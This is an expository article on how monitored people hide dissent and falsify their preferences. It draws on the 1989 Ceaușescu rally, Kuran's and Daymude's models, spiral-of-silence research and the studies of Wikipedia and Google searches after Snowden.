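# How monitored people hide dissent and mislead those who monitor them

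## How watched people mislead those who watch them

People often hide disagreement when they believe that someone who can punish them is watching. Anyone who gathers information about them then sees more approval than exists. A government may mistake this for consent, or an employer for good morale, and either may continue a policy that most people privately dislike. Economists and political scientists have studied the problem mainly in dictatorships, but it can arise wherever someone asks for opinions from people they have power over. It also concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because states and companies use AI to monitor people and because developers train AI models on the reactions of users who may feel watched.

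A standard example is the mass rally that Nicolae Ceaușescu, the leader of communist Romania since 1965, called in Bucharest on 21 December 1989 to condemn an uprising in the city of Timișoara. *In legatura cu busculada de la mitingul lui Nicolae Ceausescu* (Hall, 2013), a chapter from a doctoral dissertation, describes almost 100,000 workers, hand-picked from Bucharest's major factories, waiting below the balcony of the Central Committee building. Such meetings were scripted. Officials bused people in and told them where to stand, when to applaud and what to sing, according to the Center for History and New Media's *Video of Ceausescu's Last Speech, December 1989*.

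State radio and television carried the speech live. A few minutes in, a disturbance in the crowd stopped Ceaușescu mid-sentence. Alexandru Balan, a factory worker standing well back in the square, recalled in The Independent's *‘Shameful but necessary’* that the pause seemed to be for effect until the booing began. Before anyone cut the broadcast, the whole country could hear screams and shouts of "Down with Ceaușescu!" and "Timișoara!" and see the leader's stunned face. The transmission resumed about three minutes later, and Ceaușescu announced a rise in the minimum wage and pensions and finished the speech. That evening, Hall writes, Romanian television showed it again with cheers dubbed over the commotion. Ceaușescu fled by helicopter the next day. On 25 December a military tribunal condemned him and his wife Elena, and soldiers shot them.

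Accounts differ on what set off the disturbance. In the earliest versions, a few people shouted slogans and then pushed through the crowd to avoid capture, frightening those around them. In later versions, firecrackers went off before the shouting. Bulgarian and Yugoslav correspondents reported at the time that the police had fired tear gas at demonstrators who were trying to reach the square. Nobody knows how many of the 100,000 jeered, and some of the noise came from people trying to get away, so the rally is poor evidence of how many Romanians opposed the regime. It is better evidence that the earlier cheering was an unreliable sign of support. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, point out that Ceaușescu had addressed a cheering crowd in the same square in August 1968, when he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and that by 1989 he was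 apparently unaware of his own unpopularity. He could not have learned of it from the organised applause he had heard in the 21 years between.

### Terms

A *monitor* is anyone who gathers information about a population and acts on it. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which the monitor is an "authority", such as a government with its citizens, a corporation with its employees or a social media platform with its users.

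The next three terms come from the economist Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989). A person's *private preference* is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their *public preference* is the one they convey to others. *Preference falsification* means expressing a public preference that differs from the private one because of perceived social or political pressure. The pressure can be mild. In *Preference Falsification*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2025) describes a friend whom the United States Senate confirmed for a government job. A senator she knew had voted against her, and when she asked why, he replied that "more people supported you than voted for you". No one had threatened those senators with prison, but having to vote in the open was enough to keep them from voting for her.

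*Self-censorship* means holding back an opinion, a question or a search to avoid bad consequences. *Preference falsification* means expressing a preference one doesn't hold. An employee who thinks her manager's plan is bad censors herself if she says nothing, and falsifies her preference if she praises it. Falsification is harder to detect in data, because false praise looks like sincere praise, whereas a careful analyst may notice that an opinion is missing.

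A *chilling effect* is a fall in lawful speech, reading or searching caused by the fear of being watched or punished. *Book review* (Chen, 2026), which assesses the legal scholar Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects*, traces the term's rise to cases of the 1950s and 1960s in which the US Supreme Court struck down overreaching anti-communist laws. Lawyers have usually explained the effect as deterrence, in which people weigh the likely penalty and keep quiet. Penney objects that this account doesn't fit the evidence, because most people know too little law and calculate too little. He proposes instead that people who feel observed and are unsure of the rules conform to what they think others expect. In both accounts, people hide some of their views from those who monitor them.

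### Where the ideas come from

An ancient version of this complaint appears in *Scripta minora*, Xenophon's collected shorter works, where the poet Simonides tells the tyrant Hiero that despots are lucky in what they hear, since courtiers praise everything they do and no one speaks ill of them to their faces. Hiero asks what pleasure he can take in that silence when he knows that everyone harbours evil thoughts against him, or in praise he suspects is flattery. He isn't fooled, but he discounts all the praise he hears and cannot tell which of it, if any, is sincere.

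*The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) retells the Roman biographer Suetonius's story that Greek cities sent the emperor Nero every available prize for lyre playing. Nero gave their delegates the earliest audience of the day and private dinners, and concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. His rewards made the cities' praise as unreliable as threats could have. Wintrobe, an economist, used such cases to develop the claim now known as the *dictator's dilemma*, that repression leaves a ruler less informed about discontent and so less secure.

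Kuran had formalised this behaviour a decade earlier. *Chameleon voters and public choice* (Kuran, 1987) models open voting, in which each person weighs a private preference against social pressure and the satisfaction of being honest. The model implies that a policy few people favour in private may receive strong public support. Secret voting would prevent this, and Kuran also examines why a society might still fail to adopt it. After communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, Kuran (1991) argued in *Now out of Never* that people who had suppressed their antipathy to their governments "misled everyone, including themselves" about the chances of a successful uprising.

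### The arithmetic of reported approval

A simple formula shows how far hidden opposition can distort a survey. Let *s* be the share of the population that truly supports the government, and let *f* be the *falsification rate*, the share of its opponents who report support. All the supporters say that they approve, and so does a fraction *f* of everyone else. Reported approval *r* is therefore

r = s + (1 − s)f

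In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 400 support the government and 600 oppose it. If fear leads 80% of the opponents to claim support, a survey records 480 false approvals and 400 sincere ones, for an approval rate of 88%. In a second population of 1,000, 850 people support the government and 150 oppose it, and only 20% of the opponents, or 30 people, hide their view. The survey again records 88% approval. Nobody could tell from the survey result which government has lost the majority and which is very popular.

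Turning the formula round gives true support as s = (r − f)/(1 − f). The table applies it to the same reported figure.

| Opponents who report support (f) | True support (s) | Reported approval (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 88% |
| 20% | 85% | 88% |
| 50% | 76% | 88% |
| 80% | 40% | 88% |
| 88% | 0% | 88% |

A small error in *f* barely changes the corrected estimate when few people lie, but changes it a lot when many do. If an analyst puts *f* at 15% when it is really 20%, the estimate of true support is 86% instead of 85%. If the analyst puts *f* at 75% when it is really 80%, the estimate is 52% instead of 40%, and a government that most people oppose appears to have majority support. The analyst therefore needs to know most accurately how afraid people are in the places where they are least likely to say so.

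Falsification also hides changes in true support. A change in *s* moves *r* by only (1 − *f*) times as much. If *f* is 80%, a fall in true support from 40% to 30% lowers reported approval from 88% to 86%. Two points is about the margin of sampling error in a survey of 1,000 people, so the monitor could easily dismiss the loss of a tenth of the population as noise. If every opponent reports support, as nearly happens in a crowd that applauds on instruction, *r* is 100% whatever the value of *s*.

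Gehlbach and colleagues use an expression of the same form in their model of dictatorship. In it, a popular ruler always receives a public signal of support, and an unpopular one is more likely to receive it the more repressive the regime is. Both versions make the simplifying assumption that supporters never pretend to be opponents. That is reasonable for a state survey in a police state, but less safe in a workplace or neighbourhood where critics hold the social power. Reported approval there could fall below the true level.

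### How the error feeds on itself

The monitor acts on the figure, and its actions may change both *s* and *f*. Suppose that a government starts with true support (*s*) of 50% and that half of its opponents hide their views (*f* = 50%). Reported approval is 75%. The government then arrests some critics and watches the rest more closely. The arrests anger people, which lowers true support to 40%, and frighten them, which raises *f* to 80%. Reported approval in the next survey rises to 88%.

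In a population of 1,000, the number of real opponents rose from 500 to 600, while the number willing to admit it fell from 250 to 120. The loss of support alone would have lowered reported approval to 70%, but the added fear raised it by 18 points, to 88%. The government sees that approval has risen by 13 points and open opposition has fallen by about half, and concludes that repression worked. If it responds with more arrests, the cycle starts again with more opponents, who are less likely to speak up.

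The figures in this example are invented, and each step in the argument is an assumption that needs evidence. For the argument to hold, surveillance and punishment must make people hide more, though they might instead provoke defiance or go unnoticed. People must also hide a lot in real surveys. The crackdown must reduce private support, though it might leave opinion unchanged or please people who wanted order. The monitor must believe what it reads, as Nero did and Hiero did not. Every issue of Communist Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion, which Kuran cites in the 1991 article, carried a reminder to researchers that it was "not meant for the public", not even for friends and acquaintances. Officials who guarded poll results so closely presumably thought the results were informative, but the secrecy does not show that they took the answers at face value. Finally, the hidden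 opposition must harm the monitor at some point, which may not happen if the discontent never surfaces.

Daymude and colleagues simulated part of this loop. Their authority chooses how much dissent to tolerate, how severely to punish and how closely to watch. In each round it makes a small random change to one of these settings and keeps the change if it lowers the total cost, which combines the dissent people express with the expense of punishing them. In one run with 100,000 simulated people and the same penalty for every offence, the authority began by tolerating little dissent but had too little force to suppress the rest. Punishing nearly everyone would have been expensive, so over the first 250 rounds or so it loosened its policy until it allowed all dissent. Over the next 500 it reversed course, increasing surveillance and severity and reducing tolerance. People gave up a little of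 their dissent at a time to stay within the limit, and a cascade of self-censorship followed.

The simulation gives each person a fixed level of desired dissent, so the authority could change only how much dissent people expressed. A monitor that learns only from what people show it can therefore end up silencing dissent by trial and error, without planning to deceive itself. This outcome was not certain, because populations willing to bear punishment early on could deter the authority from adopting harsher policies. The simulation also leaves out the possibilities that repression creates new opponents and that hidden dissent later harms the authority.

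### Other reasons why approval looks high

High reported approval can have causes that call for different remedies. The most obvious is that the government has persuaded people. Successful propaganda raises *s* itself, and a persuaded citizen gives the same answer in a secret ballot as in front of an official. Persuasion and pretence are distinct in principle, but the distinction can blur over time. Gehlbach and colleagues cite models in which repression and propaganda reinforce each other, because silencing the most sceptical citizens leaves more room to persuade the rest. Kuran adds that when people hide their views, public discussion gets worse, which in turn shapes what people privately want. As a result, some people who at first only pretended to agree may come to believe what they say.

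Politeness also inflates approval. A customer may praise a mediocre service because the interviewer seems kind, without fearing any penalty. A single survey can't distinguish this from fear, so an analyst's estimate of *f* may include both. The two should respond differently when conditions change, since a wave of arrests may make people more afraid but gives them no reason to be more polite.

A survey can report a false majority even when every answer is honest, because some people refuse to take part. In the earlier example of 400 supporters and 600 opponents, if half of the opponents decline to be interviewed and everyone else answers honestly, the survey reports 57% approval (400 of 700). If the opponents stay away out of fear, this is self-censorship. A guarantee of anonymity might persuade some of them to take part, but a correction for lying would not fix the result.

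Officials can also distort citizens' views when they report them to superiors. Citizens may complain openly while a local administrator, afraid of a superior, reports that all is well. Asking the public better questions will not help in that case, because the administrator is the watched person who is falsifying. In Hall's account, the December rally was very probably Ceaușescu's own idea, and the members of the party's top committee did not dare contradict him. That evening, television broadcast the speech with dubbed cheers to mislead the public rather than the leader, though viewers had already heard the jeering live.

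## Why individuals hide what they think

People who privately oppose an unpopular ruler might all gain if they said so on the same day. But each decides alone, and whoever speaks first risks the full penalty without knowing whether anyone will follow. Models of hidden dissent start from this conflict between what would help the opponents as a group and what is safe for each of them.

### Reputation and integrity

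In the 1989 model, Kuran describes a country with a government and an opposition. Each person has a private preference *x* between 0, the government's programme, and 1, the opposition's, and chooses a public preference *y*. The person's satisfaction *V* has two parts:

V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

*R* is reputation, the rewards and punishments for being known to hold position *y*. It rises with the number of people already on that side, because members of a movement give one another company, support and a sense of importance. *N* is integrity, which preference falsification reduces more the further the public position moves from the private one.

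The formula has no term for the benefit of living under a better government. That benefit could be huge, but one person's protest has almost no effect on whether the government changes. Someone who would give a year's income to see the regime fall therefore has little reason to be the first to shout against it. The penalty for shouting, however, depends directly on what that person does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that preferences run from 0 (for the government) to 1 (for the opposition). The reputational reward for joining a camp equals the share of the population already in it, and the reward for integrity equals 1 minus the distance between a person's private preference and public position. If nobody else opposes the government, a person with a private preference of 0.8 gets 1.2 from supporting it (1 for reputation and 0.2 for integrity) and 0.8 from opposing it, so they publicly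 support a government they dislike. If they come to expect 30% of the population to oppose it, supporting it yields 0.9 and opposing it yields 1.1, so they join the opposition without having changed their mind. Someone at 0.6 would wait until the opposition reached 40%, and a loyalist at 0.1 would wait until it reached 90%. Kuran uses such differences in thresholds to explain how a small protest can grow into a sudden collapse.

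The economist Gordon Tullock's 1974 theory of revolution also leaves out the benefit of changing the regime. As Kuran describes it, integrity plays no part in Tullock's theory, so people join whichever side rewards them better, even if they consider its programme an abomination. In the example above, loyalists and dissidents would all change sides at 50%. Kuran argues that Iran in 1978–79 fits the model with integrity better. Many of the Shah's supporters moved to Ayatollah Khomeini's camp as the Shah's defeat became more likely, but they did not all move at once, and some held out at great personal risk even after his fall. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people who had more to lose from changing sides might also have moved later.

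A monitor can learn something from who dissents publicly. Because people dislike lying, those who disagree most strongly are the most likely to speak out. If people cared only about reputation, their public statements would contain no information about their private views.

Kuran's model assumes that everyone publicly backs one side or the other, so it leaves out people who say nothing or who complain a little. The model by Daymude and colleagues includes them.

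### Choosing how much dissent to show

Each person in this model has a level of *desired dissent* between 0 and 1, which is what they would express if nobody punished them. *Boldness* is how much they value acting on that desire relative to avoiding punishment. The authority sets its *tolerance*, the most dissent it allows; its *severity*, the size of the penalty; and its *surveillance*, the chance that it observes an act containing no dissent. The more dissent an act contains, the more likely the authority is to observe it. If surveillance is *v* and a person shows dissent *a*, the chance that the authority observes the act is v + (1 − v)a.

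Under *uniform* punishment, every observed act above the limit brings the same penalty. An internet shutdown works this way, because it cuts off everyone whatever they wrote. Suppose boldness is 2, severity 1, tolerance 0.2 and surveillance 0.5. A person with desired dissent of 0.5 can stop at the permitted 0.2 and avoid any penalty, or speak fully. Speaking fully is worth an extra 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6 but carries a 75% chance of a penalty of 1. The expected penalty of 0.75 is larger than the gain, so the person stops at 0.2.

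| Desired dissent | Extra value of speaking fully | Expected penalty | Dissent shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none needed | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The two sides balance at a desired dissent of 0.6. Everyone between 0.2 and 0.6 falls back to 0.2, and only people above 0.6 say all they want to say. Nobody chooses a level in between, because a person who crosses the limit at all faces the full penalty and might as well speak freely. The general formula for the upper boundary, with boldness *b*, tolerance *t* and severity *p*, is

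(bt + vp) / (b − (1 − v)p)

Raising surveillance from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the boundary only from 0.6 to about 0.68, because the authority was already likely to notice people near the boundary. At a dissent level of 0.6, the chance of being observed rises from 80% to 96%. Doubling severity to 2 would have a far larger effect. Even a person with the maximum desired dissent would then face an expected penalty of 2 for a gain of 1.6, so nobody with a boldness of 2 would exceed the limit.

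If 1,000 people have this boldness and their desired dissent is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then at the original settings 200 want no more than the authority allows, 400 hold back and 400 defy it. The 400 who hold back all show exactly 0.2, whether they are mildly irritated or close to revolt. An analyst who understood their incentives could guess from the cluster at 0.2 that they were hiding something, but not how much each was hiding. If a bad harvest raised one person's desired dissent from 0.25 to 0.55, the authority would see no change.

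If surveillance then rises to 0.9, about 84 more people cut their dissent back to the limit. The average dissent people show drops from 0.42 to 0.38, although average desired dissent is still 0.5. The authority could mistake this drop for an improvement in public mood, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Daymude and colleagues show that the same formulas hold when people act on estimates of the authority's settings, even inaccurate ones. A false rumour of better surveillance would therefore silence as many people as an actual improvement, provided they believed it.

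### When the punishment fits the offence

Under *proportional* punishment, the penalty grows with how far a person exceeds the limit, as a speeding fine often does. This reverses who defies the authority. A larger infraction is both more likely to be noticed and punished more severely, so the expected penalty grows faster than the satisfaction of speaking, which favors small infractions over large ones.

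With boldness, tolerance and surveillance as before, a severity of 1 would deter nobody, because the penalty now applies only to the excess over 0.2. At a severity of 2.5, everyone who wants to express more than 0.2 breaks the rules. Those whose desired dissent is 0.4 or less say everything they think, and the rest stop at 0.4. The authority can now measure mild discontent accurately but can't tell a moderate critic from a would-be revolutionary. Under uniform punishment, by contrast, its fiercest opponents spoke openly and the moderates hid.

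Daymude and colleagues suggest that China works roughly like the proportional case. They cite the "lying flat" meme of 2021, in which people expressed disaffection with overwork culture, mostly online, where the stakes were low. This illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because nobody measured how much dissent those people wanted to express.

The reversal depends on imperfect surveillance. If the authority sees everything, how much dissent people want to express no longer affects whether they defy a proportional penalty. Those whose boldness at least equals the penalty's severity express all their dissent, and everyone else stays within the permitted limit.

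### How boldness changes what the authority does

For any population in the model, the authority can silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, observing everything and threatening a penalty that nobody is willing to bear. Nobody then dissents, so it never has to carry out the threat. A real government is unlikely to know how bold its citizens are or to be able to introduce such a policy all at once, which is why the simulated authority has to search for a policy by trial and error.

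Daymude and colleagues tested when the authority succeeds in suppressing dissent by varying the population's average desired dissent and average boldness, running 50 trials of 10,000 rounds for each combination. When average boldness was low, the authority usually came to suppress nearly all dissent with little actual punishment. When boldness was high and average desired dissent was between about 0.05 and 0.35, it almost never found a policy that suppressed dissent, and it ended up tolerating nearly everything. The divide was sharper under proportional punishment, where the authority learned to suppress dissent when average boldness was below about 1.2 and kept trying different tolerant policies above that level.

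The difference arises because punishing many people takes more resources than punishing a few. Once most people have silenced themselves, the authority has enough resources to punish those who still dissent. In these simulations, large-scale punishment therefore tended to follow mass compliance, and people who gave way early made later repression easier. Social influence may not help the dissidents either. In a preliminary analysis, Daymude and colleagues let people shift their desires or boldness towards the average of their neighbours, and this almost always moved the few bold dissidents towards the cautious majority.

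Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* (2026) acknowledges that the model omits people who support the authority, and that the researchers lack data to test the model because nobody can observe what people would have said without an authority present. The model also concerns self-censorship more than preference falsification. Its citizens can show less dissent than they feel, or none, but the model doesn't distinguish silence from praise for the ruler.

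### Fear of the state and fear of other people

A state can fine, imprison or kill, but it usually has to detect the offence first. Friends and colleagues punish with ridicule, coldness or exclusion, and they rarely need surveillance because they hear what the person says directly. In the interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Mounk suggested that people worry less about serious penalties than about how others will look at them at the next dinner party. Kuran answered that both matter, and that dinner parties also give people clues about how private opinion is changing.

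Academic discussion of free speech has also shifted from focusing only on the state towards threats from society, according to Elford (2026) in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*. A survey described in *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence* suggests that the two kinds of threat don't always rise together. In it, three to four times as many Americans said they did not feel free to express themselves as had said so in the McCarthy era, when officials were hunting for communists. People may have changed what they mean by feeling free, but fear of the government alone would not easily explain such a large increase.

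*What Drives Censorship on College Campuses?* (Arcidiacono, Dowd and Lilley, 2026) found clearer evidence of peer pressure at Duke University, a selective private university in the United States where students lean left. Conservative students held back more than liberal ones and were far more likely to give fear of social exclusion as the reason. The same student was more likely to keep quiet on topics where their views were relatively conservative, and liberals were more likely than conservatives to hold back with people outside Duke, so the difference was not because conservatives are quieter people.

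Fellow citizens, like states, can also use information against people. Political doxing means publishing someone's personal details to intimidate or harass them for their views. CU Boulder Today's *Fear of political doxing may push some Americans out of public life* (2026) reports research suggesting that doxing discourages civic participation, particularly among people whose political views are less firm.

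People may fear disapproval from peers who actually agree with them. This can happen under *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. Suppose that eight of ten committee members dislike a plan, but all ten praise it. Each of the eight may conclude that they are nearly alone and keep praising it to avoid disapproval. Kuran explains that such errors last because people know only their own views and perhaps those of relatives and close friends, and few would pay to survey everyone else when most of the benefit would go to others.

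People may also misjudge how harsh the disapproval would be. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs*, reports research suggesting that people expect their political allies to judge them more severely for changing their minds than the allies really do. But people sometimes make some allowance for the views of those who stay silent. In online experiments with 3,152 participants in the United States, Morales and Samahita (2025), in *Conformity and Silence*, asked people to guess what others thought about two disputed questions of race and gender. Participants guessed that opinion overall was further to the right than opinion among those willing to publish their answers.

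If pluralistic ignorance is the only reason people stay silent, accurate information can solve the problem. The eight committee members could speak once they learned that all eight held the same view. Citizens who learn that most of their neighbours hate the secret police still risk punishment for speaking, although their numbers may give them some protection.

### The spiral of silence

The German pollster Noelle-Neumann set out the best-known theory of silence among peers in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974). The theory assumes that people fear isolation more than being wrong, so they watch which opinions seem to be gaining ground and go quiet if theirs is not among them. Their silence makes the losing opinion look rarer than it is, which discourages others who hold it from speaking, even when no government threatens them.

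Noelle-Neumann tested the idea by asking West Germans whether they would join other passengers on a long train journey in a conversation about a controversial subject. In August 1972, among people who expected socialism to establish itself in the country, 53% of the 229 who welcomed the prospect said they would discuss it, compared with only 28% of the larger group, the 388 who saw it as a danger. The gap appeared both among people interested in politics (67% against 43%) and among the rest (34% against 16%).

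Noelle-Neumann's comparison did not adjust for sex, age or income, although the same surveys showed that men, younger people and those with higher incomes were generally more willing to talk. If the people who welcomed socialism were younger, age could account for part of the gap. The theory failed on two other topics. Opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, were minorities of 17% to 25% but were at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann suggested that a long struggle can reduce a minority to a "hard core" that no longer minds isolation. That may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless researchers can say in advance which minorities are hard cores.

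Later research supports a modest effect. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018), which combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants, found a correlation of 0.10 between believing that others share one's opinion and being willing to express it, which means that one accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. The correlation was no weaker online than offline. It was strongest, at 0.34 (about 12% of the variation), in conversations with family, friends or neighbours about issues that people experience directly. People may therefore be most careful around those they would least like to lose.

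An effect of that size could still matter if it grew as each silence encouraged the next. Few studies have followed people long enough to check. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, surveyed the same people three times about unemployment and found support for this process.

Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, found a larger difference on Reddit, a site made up of separately run discussion communities. Existing posts omit the opinions that people withhold, so the researchers had a language model propose contentious topics and community members check their relevance. In 439 survey responses from 12 political communities, people who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time and were half as likely to post as those who believed they were in the majority. These figures imply that people who felt they were in the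 majority also stayed silent about four times in ten, so fear of disagreement can't explain all of the silence. Strict moderation was associated with less willingness to share minority views, although the researchers had expected it to make minorities feel safer.

Most of this evidence is correlational, and shyness may make a person both speak less and feel outnumbered. The experiments by Morales and Samahita come closer to identifying a cause. Participants who were told beforehand that their opinions might be published reported more left-wing views on average, in line with the opinions that people were most willing to publish at the time. Reading about people who had lost their jobs over social media posts had a weak effect that was not statistically significant. Learning that a high share of earlier participants had agreed to publish under their own names made people more willing to do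 the same, but only if they had not read about the lost jobs. Participants were told how many others had agreed to publish but not what those others believed, so the result shows that people are more willing to speak when others do, which differs slightly from Noelle-Neumann's claim.

### Hard cases

Some people are difficult to classify by Kuran's definition of preference falsification, which takes the secret ballot as its standard.

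Some people no longer know what they think. Kuran's model takes private preferences as given, but Noelle-Neumann argues that people who see their opinion losing ground become less sure of it as well as quieter about it. After years of repeating an official line, a citizen might have no other opinion to express, even in the polling booth. That citizen is not falsifying a preference, even if earlier falsification produced the opinion. The answer is sincere, but a monitor would be wrong to assume that it would survive a year of open debate. If the citizen has no settled view at all, the public answer misrepresents nothing, and an analyst would do better to record "undecided" than to guess at a hidden preference.

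Someone who stays silent from indifference isn't falsifying a preference or censoring themselves, since they aren't holding anything back to avoid unpleasant consequences, but in practice indifference is hard to distinguish from caution. In the Duke survey, which covered 498 undergraduates according to Dolan (2026), in *Moderate students self-censor the most on campus, survey finds*, students with moderate views spoke up least. Arcidiacono and colleagues link this to lower confidence and to seeing the issues as less important. In *Rational Silence and False Polarization*, Sarkar (2024) describes a model, developed with Gillian Hadfield, that combines indifference and caution. In the model, heated language from the other side makes speaking less pleasant, and moderates drop out first because they have less to gain from speaking. The public then looks more divided to observers, although nobody's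 opinion has changed. A silent student who would speak if doing so had no unpleasant consequences is self-censoring rather than indifferent, however mild the deterrent.

A person who exaggerates their dissent to please dissenting friends is falsifying their preferences, because the definition covers lies in either direction. The model by Daymude and colleagues can't represent this, since nobody in it expresses more dissent than they feel. Kuran's model can, because in it people who privately prefer the government join the opposition once it becomes large enough to reward them. Kuran notes that many in the crowds who shouted "Death to the Shah" in Iran had done well under the Shah and stood to lose everything under a religious government. A person who exaggerates dissent to friends might also praise the government to an official on the same day, and would then have two public preferences,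 one for each audience. An analyst measuring falsification therefore has to specify who was listening.

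## Whether surveillance makes people censor themselves

The models in the previous section are based on the assumption that people hold back when they think someone is watching. Nobody can count the searches that people decided not to make, so most researchers compare what people did before and after the public suddenly learned something about surveillance.

Researchers have most often studied this question using June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting user data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. PRISM had covered Google since January 2009, so studies of June 2013 measure the effect of learning about surveillance that was already under way.

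### Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney counted visits to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs, suicide attacks and eco-terrorism. He took the subjects from the terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, so that he was not choosing them himself. He didn't assume that readers knew about this list. He also asked 415 people to rate the subjects from 1 to 5. On average they thought reading about them was unlikely to cause trouble with the government (1.95), but were more inclined to avoid them if they knew the government was monitoring people online (2.62).

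Penney used an *interrupted time series*, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the event

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the monthly growth before the event, *c* is the sudden jump or drop when it happens, and *d* is the change in monthly growth afterwards. "After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. Comparing only the averages before and after the event would mix these up. An article that had been losing readers for a year would have a lower average after June 2013 even without Snowden's disclosures, and steady growth could hide a real drop.

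The data cover about 81 million page views from January 2012 to August 2014. The table shows the drop in June 2013 as a share of views in May.

| Wikipedia articles | Drop in June 2013 | Significant change in trend afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | 34% | No |
| 47 on terrorism, without "Hamas" | 24% | Yes, from growth to decline |
| 30 on terrorism, rated most sensitive | 26% | Yes, from growth to decline |
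| 23 on domestic security | 19% (7% after a correction) | No |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | No |
| 26 of the most popular | 7% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | No |

Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, gives the fall in views as nearly 30%. His own estimates depend on whether the article about Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, is included. That article got 1.2 million views in July 2014 because of fighting in Gaza, compared with a monthly average of about 72,000 outside the two months of heaviest interest. Leaving it out is reasonable, but Penney's evidence of a lasting chill across the full set of articles depends on doing so. Total views kept growing after June 2013 if the Hamas article is included, but if it is excluded, growth of about 41,000 views a month turned into a loss of about 26,000 a month.

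Visits to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% that month. If the 47 terrorism articles had followed the rest of the site, every 100 views in May would have become 85 in June. Instead they became 76, about a tenth fewer than 85. But views of the popular articles and those on infrastructure hardly fell, so it is unclear what would have happened to the terrorism articles without Snowden's disclosures. Depending on the comparison, surveillance might explain a fall in views of between about a tenth and about a quarter.

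The domestic security articles, which covered government agencies and similar subjects, are the closest match to the terrorism articles, but their result is the least clear. Penney calls their 19% drop statistically insignificant, but his table gives a p-value of 0.010, meaning that chance would produce a change at least that large about once in a hundred times. The drop shrinks to 7% and becomes insignificant only after he corrects for the tendency of each month's views to resemble the previous month's. He also analysed each group separately and did not test the differences between them. A rough calculation from his standard errors, treating the groups as independent, suggests that chance could explain the corrected gap between the terrorism and security articles (25% against 7%) but is less likely to explain the gap between the terrorism and infrastructure articles (26% against 2%).

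Penney knew of no evidence that the authorities had punished anyone for reading Wikipedia, so he doubts that fear of prosecution explains the whole drop. His doubt fits the emphasis on conformity in his later book, but the page counts can't confirm it because they don't record readers' motives. They also don't show where the readers lived or whether they found the same information elsewhere.

### Searching on Google

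Search data at least allow comparisons between countries. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) collected weekly Google search volumes for 282 terms throughout 2013, in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Some terms came from the Homeland Security list, some from young people asked to name embarrassing subjects, and the rest from Google's 50 top searches of the year. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get them into trouble. "Pipe bomb" scored 4 out of 5 for trouble with the government, while "pork", also on the Homeland Security list, scored 1.16.

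Relative to the harmless terms, searches for terms with an above-average risk of getting the searcher into trouble with the government fell by 3.3 points in the United States and 1.9 points elsewhere, on an index that runs to 100 and averaged about 13. Marthews and Tucker describe the overall fall as roughly 10%, although a fall of two points from 13 would be nearer 15%. Google publishes only the index, so nobody outside the company can convert it into a number of searches.

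An earlier version of the paper reported a fall of about 5% in the United States. Tucker had expected none, according to her note to Wittes in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014). Her co-author, who ran an advocacy group, had thought there might be one. Some reports claimed that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called this a wild exaggeration of a "small but definite change".

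People outside the United States also cut back on searches that might embarrass them in front of a friend, such as "eating disorder", but Americans didn't. Marthews and Tucker suggest that the foreign users were reacting instinctively to learning that their searches were not private, but caution that ten countries are too few to test explanations of the difference.

Some people may have taken their sensitive searches to another search engine. DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google at the end of 2013, which Marthews and Tucker treat as too little to matter. But searches for pipe bombs are also a tiny share of Google's traffic, so a few of the most worried users switching could still account for part of the fall in sensitive searches.

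### Whether attention had moved to other news

The main objection to both studies is that people may have lost interest in these subjects for reasons unrelated to surveillance. Bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, seven weeks before the first Snowden story. If more people read about terrorism in April and May because of the attack, the number would have dropped in June as the news faded.

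Most of Penney's comparison groups can't settle this. The articles on infrastructure and popular culture show whether people were leaving Wikipedia in general, but a bombing would not have sent many readers to either. It might well have sent readers to the articles on security agencies, and readership of those fell too before the correction. Penney also found that, with Hamas excluded, readership kept declining through August 2014. This is better evidence against the objection, because a brief burst of interest in the spring of 2013 would not make readership keep falling a year later.

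Marthews and Tucker ran several tests on their search data:

- They repeated the analysis for 2012 with an imaginary disclosure in the same week of June and found no effect. This makes a regular summer dip unlikely, but it can't rule out a one-off event in 2013.
- They narrowed the data to five weeks on either side of 6 June, which leaves out the two weeks after the Boston bombing. The estimated effect in the United States barely changed.
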